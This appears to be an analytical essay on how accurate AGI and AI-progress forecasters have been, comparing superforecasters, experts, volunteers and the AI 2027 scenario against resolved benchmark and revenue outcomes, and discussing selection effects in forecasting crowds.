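Organisers can do some of the selecting themselves. The Good Judgment Project, which competed in a tournament sponsored by US intelligence from 2011 to 2015, named the top 2% of its forecasters each year as superforecasters and put them in elite teams. Luck had presumably helped some of them reach the top 2%, but *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that their lead didn't shrink in the year after they were selected, and that this held two years in a row.

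Skill is only part of the explanation, because the project also gave the superforecasters able and motivated teammates when it selected them. Mellers and colleagues conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". To separate the effect of skill from that of teammates, the project would have had to leave some randomly chosen top performers in their old groups.

Karvetski and colleagues provide a broader measure from the same tournament. Across three pairs of consecutive seasons, forecasters' accuracy in one season had an average correlation of 0.70 with their accuracy in the next. At that correlation, a forecaster two standard deviations above average one season would be expected to be 1.4 above it the next. However, the researchers multiplied accuracy by the share of questions each person answered, so the correlation partly reflects people who keep answering many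 questions. They also included only people who were active in both seasons of a pair.

Past accuracy was a much weaker predictor of whether a single forecast would beat the crowd. That correlation was only 0.13, so a forecaster's record explained less than 2% of the variation. A good forecaster's advantage is small on any one question, such as when AGI will arrive, and becomes visible only over many questions.

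### How small should a select crowd be?

If past accuracy predicts future accuracy, organisers could ignore most of the crowd. In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) argue for ranking people by a sign of ability, such as their accuracy on recent questions, and averaging only the answers of the best few. In their simulations and analysis of existing data, the average of the top five was accurate in a wide range of situations.

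The formula for the error of an average shows how a few good forecasters can be more accurate together than a larger crowd. Suppose 30 forecasters each have a typical error of ten years, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.3. Their average is typically off by 5.7 years. If the best five have typical errors of eight years and the same correlation, their average is typically off by 5.3 years.

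That advantage is easy to lose. If the best five think alike and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is off by 6.2 years, which is worse than the average of all 30. If the ranking picked people who are good at something else, and their typical error is still ten years, the average of five of them is off by 6.6 years when their errors have a correlation of 0.3.

Karvetski and colleagues took the first 30 forecasts on each question and compared select crowds, the top 20 or top ten by various measures, with all 30. Ranking people by past accuracy gave some of the clearest improvements over the average of all 30. Fewer methods improved on the median, which already limits the influence of outliers. Organisers who use medians, as AI surveys and forecasting platforms mostly do, therefore have less to gain from choosing an elite.

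### When membership keeps changing

Both free choice and selection by organisers change a group's membership over time. Economists have long faced this with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular American survey whose members come and go. In *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts by a Panel of Changing Composition* (2011), Engelberg, Manski and Williams argue against comparing the survey's averages over time without accounting for who took part.

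Changes in who answers a survey can reverse the direction of its trend. For example, 30 economists might forecast inflation of 2% on average. Six who forecast 3% then leave, and six newcomers who forecast 1.5% replace them, while the 24 who stay each raise their forecast by 0.2 percentage points. The survey's average falls to 1.86%, although everyone who answered both times now expects higher inflation.

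Turnover also makes it harder to give more weight to people with good records. A common way to combine forecasts is to estimate each person's weight from past errors, which requires a shared history. Capistrán and Timmermann (2009), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, found that entry and exit can badly disrupt such methods. A simpler approach worked well on economic data: take the plain average and correct it for its past bias.

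Neither remedy is easy to apply to AGI forecasts. Following the same people would work for a few years, but if 10% of a panel's members left each year, only 23% of its 2026 members would remain in 2040. Correcting the average for past bias requires past outcomes, and there are none yet for AGI forecasts.

### A question about AGI in 2040

Letting people choose whether to answer helps when accurate forecasters are more likely to answer, and hurts when people who err in one direction are more likely to answer than people who err in the other. Both can happen at once. Suppose the best possible forecast, given everything anyone knows, is a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2040. Of 100 people, 20 are well informed and say 40%, 40 are enthusiasts who say 70%, and 40 are sceptics who say 10%. If everyone answers, the average is 40%, because the enthusiasts' and sceptics' errors cancel out.

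If people choose whether to answer, and 80% of the informed people, 40% of the enthusiasts and 10% of the sceptics do, the respondents are 16 informed people, 16 enthusiasts and four sceptics. They are better informed than the whole group, and their individual forecasts are off by 17 points on average instead of 24, but their combined forecast is 50%, ten points too high.

Free choice helps only if people who think they know more are more accurate, and people need feedback to learn to judge what they know. The remaining errors must also be independent enough to cancel out, and the scoring must not discourage people from taking part for reasons unrelated to what they know.

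It is doubtful that people can judge how much they know about when AGI will arrive. They have had years of practice at noticing whether they know a fact about geography, but they haven't had that practice with AGI's arrival, because it hasn't happened. They could easily mistake interest in the subject for knowledge of it. A machine-learning researcher who understands how uncertain the question is may decline to answer, while someone who has read one persuasive essay answers with confidence. Bennett warns that when more confident people are less accurate, a crowd whose members choose which questions to answer may do worse than one whose members don't, although he considers such cases rare. Organisers could adapt his impossible questions to AI, for instance by asking about invented benchmarks, to find out which volunteers recognise the limits of their knowledge.

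Feedback will come too late to help, because someone who forecasts in October 2026 that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2040 must wait more than 14 years to be proved right. The year-to-year correlation of 0.70 came from questions that stayed open for only weeks or months.

Organisers can measure ability in other ways while they wait for results. Cognitive tests predict forecasting accuracy without requiring months of forecasts, and *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) presents short versions. Karvetski and colleagues used a language model to score people's written reasons for signs of good and bad reasoning, such as citing statistics or expressing extreme confidence. The scores were better at detecting weak forecasters than the best ones, so they might help an AGI panel discount careless answers. But the researchers validated them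 mainly on political questions, and a well-argued AGI forecast can still be wrong by decades.

AGI forecasters are also not very independent, since they read the same reports and look at the same charts of AI progress. In *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023), Atwell and Twyman point out that good information can make each person more accurate without improving the group, if everybody chooses the same information and uses it the same way. Seeing other people's answers can do more damage. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* reports that crowds who saw the consensus before answering did worse than crowds who saw no one else's answers, whereas seeing the most recent or the most confident answers made little difference. AGI forecasters on Metaculus usually see the consensus too.

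Organisers can do more about scoring than about the other conditions. They can pay a flat fee for answering the 2040 question, or compare forecasters only with others who answered it. They could also assign the question to a random sample of the platform's users and compare their answers with those of people who chose it. If nearly everyone in the sample answered, the difference would show how far choice had moved that platform's forecast, long before anyone knew which group was right. It wouldn't show what people who had never joined the platform think.

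Questions about nearer milestones, such as whether an AI model will reach a given score by next June, meet more of the conditions because forecasters can learn within months which AI questions they are good at. The forecasters' errors may still be far from independent.

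## How accurate have these groups been about AI so far?

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI's arrival yet, but enough shorter-term questions about AI have resolved to compare forecasters. Many of these questions are about the top score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that developers use to compare AI systems. Most groups in the table predicted lower scores than AI systems achieved. The clearest exceptions are two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, both made by people who expect AGI soon.

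The table takes the 2022 tournament's results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. For the institute's current panel, it uses *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and the spring 2026 survey that asked about AGI. Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) covers an older contest, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey by the website AI Digest. The last rows concern *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. They use the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which is a self-assessment.

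| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind contestants, 2021 | MATH (competition problems), June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
| Hypermind contestants, 2021 | MMLU (exam questions), June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too slow |
| Metaculus contestants | 69 questions on AI progress | Various | Benchmarks higher, computing power and papers lower | Mixed |
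| AI researchers, 2022 | AI writes simple Python code | About 2027 | 2024 at the latest | Too slow |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Scores reached on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% likely | All reached | Too slow |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same three scores | 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% likely | All reached | Too slow |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% likely | July 2025 | Too slow |
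| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same olympiad result | 2.3% likely | July 2025 | Too slow |
| Panel experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming tasks), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too slow |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | Longest software task with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Open |
| Panel superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Open |
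| Panel public, spring 2026 | The same | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Too slow |
| AI Digest volunteers | RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| AI Digest volunteers | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| AI Digest volunteers | Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| AI Digest volunteers | OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
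| AI Digest volunteers | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| AI Digest volunteers | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| AI Digest volunteers | Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | Too high |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
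| *AI 2027* | OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly slow |
| *AI 2027* | A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Too fast |
| *AI 2027* | Overall pace of progress in 2025 | 100% | 58% to 66% | Too fast |

### The older records

In an early forecasting contest in 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, offered prizes on the platform Hypermind for predicting scores on four benchmarks. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), he reported that scores on the two benchmarks in the table had risen much faster than the contestants expected. The score on a third, which tests recognising actions in video, was within three points of the forecast. Progress on the fourth, which tests classifying images altered to fool the machine, was slightly slower than forecast.

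Metaculus published its own record in 2023, after critics called its AI forecasts little better than chance. On 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, its combined forecast had an average Brier score of 0.207 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. In a simulation, even perfectly calibrated forecasts scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because many of the questions were close to toss-ups. On 88 questions with numerical answers, the combined forecast scored 0.096 and a flat guess across the whole range scored 0.172 (lower is again better). These scores don't measure whether users expected faster or slower progress than occurred.

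Prieto checked whether forecasters tended to overestimate or underestimate AI progress, using a contest that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Across all 69 resolved questions, the forecasts leaned neither way, because entrants who underestimated benchmarks also overestimated computing power and the number of AI papers. Forecasts that were too optimistic usually missed by a lot. The outcome fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, a range that should contain four times as many outcomes if forecasters are well calibrated. Prieto doubts that all these measures track AI progress, since the computing questions were mostly about supercomputers that run scientific simulations.

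Milestones from the AI Impacts surveys are harder to score because nobody officially decides when one has been reached. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and language models could arguably do so by 2023. The researchers also expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop worker by about 2022, which didn't happen.

### Experts against superforecasters

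The experts in the 2022 tournament gave the actual outcomes on the three benchmarks and the olympiad an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. When the tournament closed in October 2022, the best MATH score was already four times what Steinhardt's contestants had expected for that summer, but both the experts and the superforecasters still thought the next jump was unlikely.

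Yet the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the experts and the superforecasters. It has scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, which also covered energy, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. On climate technology, the experts did worse. The median expert thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

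In both fields, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did. If people who are optimistic about a technology are more likely to work on it, experts will be more accurate when progress is fast and less accurate when it is slow. The experts' better record on AI may be due more to this selection effect than to insight into AI. Another fast year wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the experts would be expected to do better in either case. A slow year might help distinguish the two if the experts had forecast it.

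Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the recent trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

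### The current panel

In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, but three different problems between them, so the gain over those models combined was from three problems to five.

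The forecast about software tasks uses figures from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task takes a human expert and then checks whether AI can do it. METR's update on 8 May 2026 came three days before the survey closed, so a few panelists may have seen it. The new figure, 3 hours 6 minutes, was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and 24 minutes below the superforecasters' median, the highest of the three.

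Early results like these bias the record towards underestimates. A forecast of the highest score by the end of 2026 can be proved wrong early only if it is too low, because one that is too high can still come true until the deadline. If a panel forecasts ten such scores and gets five too low and five too high, an observer in June might find three underestimates and no overestimates. The early misses would all be underestimates even if the panel had no tendency to underestimate AI, though it may well have one.

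The same caution applies to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). Its author, who works at METR, wrote that software forecasts made a month earlier already felt "much too conservative".

### Volunteers who expect AI soon

AI Digest found its 421 forecasters mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, whereas the AI Impacts respondents gave it a 50% chance by 2042. If self-selected enthusiasts overestimate how fast AI will advance, this group's forecasts should have been too high. The group overestimated progress on one benchmark and underestimated it on two. The actual gain was about 0.8 times the forecast gain on SWE-bench Verified and about 1.7 times on Cybench.

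Revenue was the biggest surprise. Part of the error came from the survey, which used an old figure for OpenAI and so gave a starting revenue of $4.7 billion, when the right figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. The volunteers underestimated revenue by almost half even though, as Epoch AI points out, they were probably more bullish about near-term AI than almost anyone.

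Their accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low and those made afterwards were about 10% too high, so the errors partly cancelled in the combined figure.

Volunteers also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangers. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as the score for answering 50% each time.

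The survey also provides rare evidence about overconfidence on AI questions, because respondents could add a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Of the ranges for the five benchmarks, 81% contained the true value, compared with only 65% of those for revenue and public concern. The volunteers were therefore well calibrated about benchmarks but overconfident about AI's effects on the world.

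That result may not represent all respondents, because fewer than four in ten respondents to any question gave a valid range, and those who did may be more careful than the rest. A single surprising score could also have fallen outside most of the ranges for a benchmark.

### *AI 2027* and its authors

*AI 2027* contained enough dates and figures for its authors to compare them with events. For each quantity, they estimated the actual pace of change as a share of the predicted pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose only 2.5 points by mid-2025, compared with 13 in the scenario. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while company valuations were behind it.

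The headline pace of roughly 65% comes from averaging the predictions within categories, such as computing power, and then averaging across categories. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors prefer the lower figure because they think computing power matters less than what AI can do with it.

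The grade also depends on which forecast is used for comparison and on the estimated starting point. METR's measure of coding tasks rose at 1.04 times the pace in the authors' central model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors said this is mostly because they now think they had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, so the low grade mostly reflects a wrong starting point rather than slow progress.

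The grade also doesn't measure what the team expected. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a member of the team, describes the scenario as something like an 80th-percentile fast outcome, which would mean the team saw about a four in five chance that events would move more slowly. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, considered 2027 the single most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but his median was 2028. The middle of 2027 is 27 months after April 2025, and the middle of 2028 is 39 months after it, so a world on course for Kokotajlo's median would move at about 69% of the scenario's pace, which is close to the grade.

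Members of the AI Futures Project did well as individual forecasters. In the AI Digest survey, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They did particularly well on Cybench, where progress was faster than most people expected. Their worst results came from overestimating progress, on SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and on RE-Bench for Larsen and Kokotajlo. This record is also subject to a selection effect, because it covers only staff who agreed to be named alongside their forecasts. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, stayed anonymous because he was in charge of deciding the outcomes and choosing the scoring method.

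Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, another well-known early forecast, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open, and two as too early to grade.

### Does selection explain the errors?

If people's reasons for joining a group determined their errors, generalists and broad panels would underestimate the speed of AI progress, and committed believers in short timelines would overestimate it. The 2022 superforecasters did underestimate it, as did the AI researchers in their forecasts about text, and perhaps the expert panel.

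The second half has less support. SWE-bench Verified is the main case in which people with short timelines clearly overestimated AI progress, and two groups made the same mistake. According to a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, OpenAI said in 2026 that the benchmark had flawed tests. If some tests reject correct answers, they lower scores, and the forecasts were less wrong about AI than they look. OpenAI also said that models had seen some of the solutions in training, which would raise scores. The AI Digest volunteers underestimated progress on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, despite their early HLMI dates. Prieto describes an older contest between top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, whose 34 resolved questions showed no lean towards fast or slow progress.

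The superforecasters' tendency to expect slower progress than the experts did may not last either, since by spring 2026 they expected slightly faster progress. Selection for good political forecasting can't explain a tendency that disappears, but ignorance of AI might, if four years of news have reduced it. The change could also have occurred because the two groups of superforecasters contain different people.

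These comparisons involve different questions, formats and years, so a group's forecasts can look too slow merely because they were made before ChatGPT. The best comparison within one survey is between AI Digest volunteers who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but its average accuracy score on those questions was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for the second group (higher is better). Individual accuracy scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and a difference between the groups at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

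### Fewer surprises than questions

The records contain less evidence than you might expect from the number of rows. If the four AI results from the 2022 tournament were independent, multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. But language models improving faster than expected could explain all four results. In that case, the evidence is closer to that from a single question, which favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1.

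The choice of benchmarks also affects how accurate forecasters appear. Organisers rarely ask for next year's score on a test that AI has already mastered or that no developer cares about. Once a benchmark becomes popular, companies work to raise their scores on it, and Epoch AI notes that this is some people's job. Scores on popular benchmarks will therefore tend to rise faster than AI ability as a whole. Forecasters who underestimate these scores may be underestimating the effort that goes into benchmarks rather than the speed of AI progress.

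High benchmark scores may also not carry over to useful work. METR found that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the code changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests, according to the same discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog. By the maintainers' standard, the length of task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can handle falls from about 50 minutes to about eight. If that length doubles every six months, a sixfold drop puts real ability about 16 months behind the benchmark. That delay would matter a lot to a forecast of AGI in 2027 but very little to a forecast of 2050. It would be longer if the gap is wider on harder tasks.

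Evidence about AI's usefulness is mixed. A randomised trial by METR found that experienced programmers took longer when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools, whereas Anthropic's technical staff later reported a median twofold speed-up in their coding. Revenue, the closest measure of what customers will pay for, grew faster than either the AI Digest volunteers or *AI 2027* predicted. So the claim that AI is impressive but not useful doesn't explain all the forecasting errors.

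### Do accurate forecasters give different AGI dates?

The Forecasting Research Institute hoped to use accuracy on short-term questions to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust. It divided the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. However, the comparison covered risks rather than dates, and most of the 38 questions weren't about AI, so accuracy on AI questions could still be related to forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

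There is slight evidence, at the group level, of a link between accuracy on short-term questions and earlier dates for advanced AI. Hadshar reports the tournament's forecasts for an "advanced AI" whose required abilities include passing a two-hour Turing test and solving programming problems from job interviews. The median AI expert said 2046 and the median superforecaster 2060, so the group that gave higher probabilities to the fast benchmark results also gave the earlier date. But only nine AI experts answered. A general belief in fast progress would also produce both forecasts, and being right about the next three years doesn't show that the belief holds for the next twenty.

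The tournament's participants didn't have stable dates to compare, either. The median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, which used a more demanding definition, the median probability of AGI by 2070 was only 13%. About 26% of superforecasters then gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years. If forecasters' dates depend on which question they saw last, any link between their accuracy and their dates also depends on that question.

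Forecasters can also disagree about AGI dates for reasons that benchmark questions don't test. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how much a high score means, so even if both forecast every benchmark perfectly, that wouldn't show who is right about AGI. The AI Futures Project notes that the AI Digest volunteers' good benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030, the volunteers' median date, but that inference assumes they were also right about what the benchmarks mean.

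A resolved question helps to judge between early and late AGI forecasts only if the people who made them gave it different probabilities. For example, people who expect AGI in 2032 might give a benchmark result a 60% chance, and people who expect it in 2060 might give it 50%. If the result happens, someone who thought both camps equally likely to be right should raise their probability for the early camp from 50% to only about 55%. Ten such results in a row would raise it to 86%, if the results were independent. A single result that the early camp had given 60% and the late camp 20% would raise it from 50% to 75%.

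One question from the tournament could distinguish the groups' accuracy more clearly. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the median AI expert gave 9%, though only five AI experts answered. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one, which is only weak evidence that they were right.

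Prieto found that accuracy was no worse on questions about two years away than on those less than a year away. This is encouraging, but most predicted AGI dates are much further off. Older evidence is less encouraging. Armstrong and Sotala, cited by Sarma and colleagues, found that the experts' dates in the MIRI collection looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had already failed.

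Even forecasters who grade their own predictions can change their dates quickly. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's previous model had. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November 2026, the project had published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but thinks that some people are overreacting and that much of the evidence had been available for months. If the new date proves right, the grading of 2025 progress as slow will have been a poor guide to 2026 and 2027.
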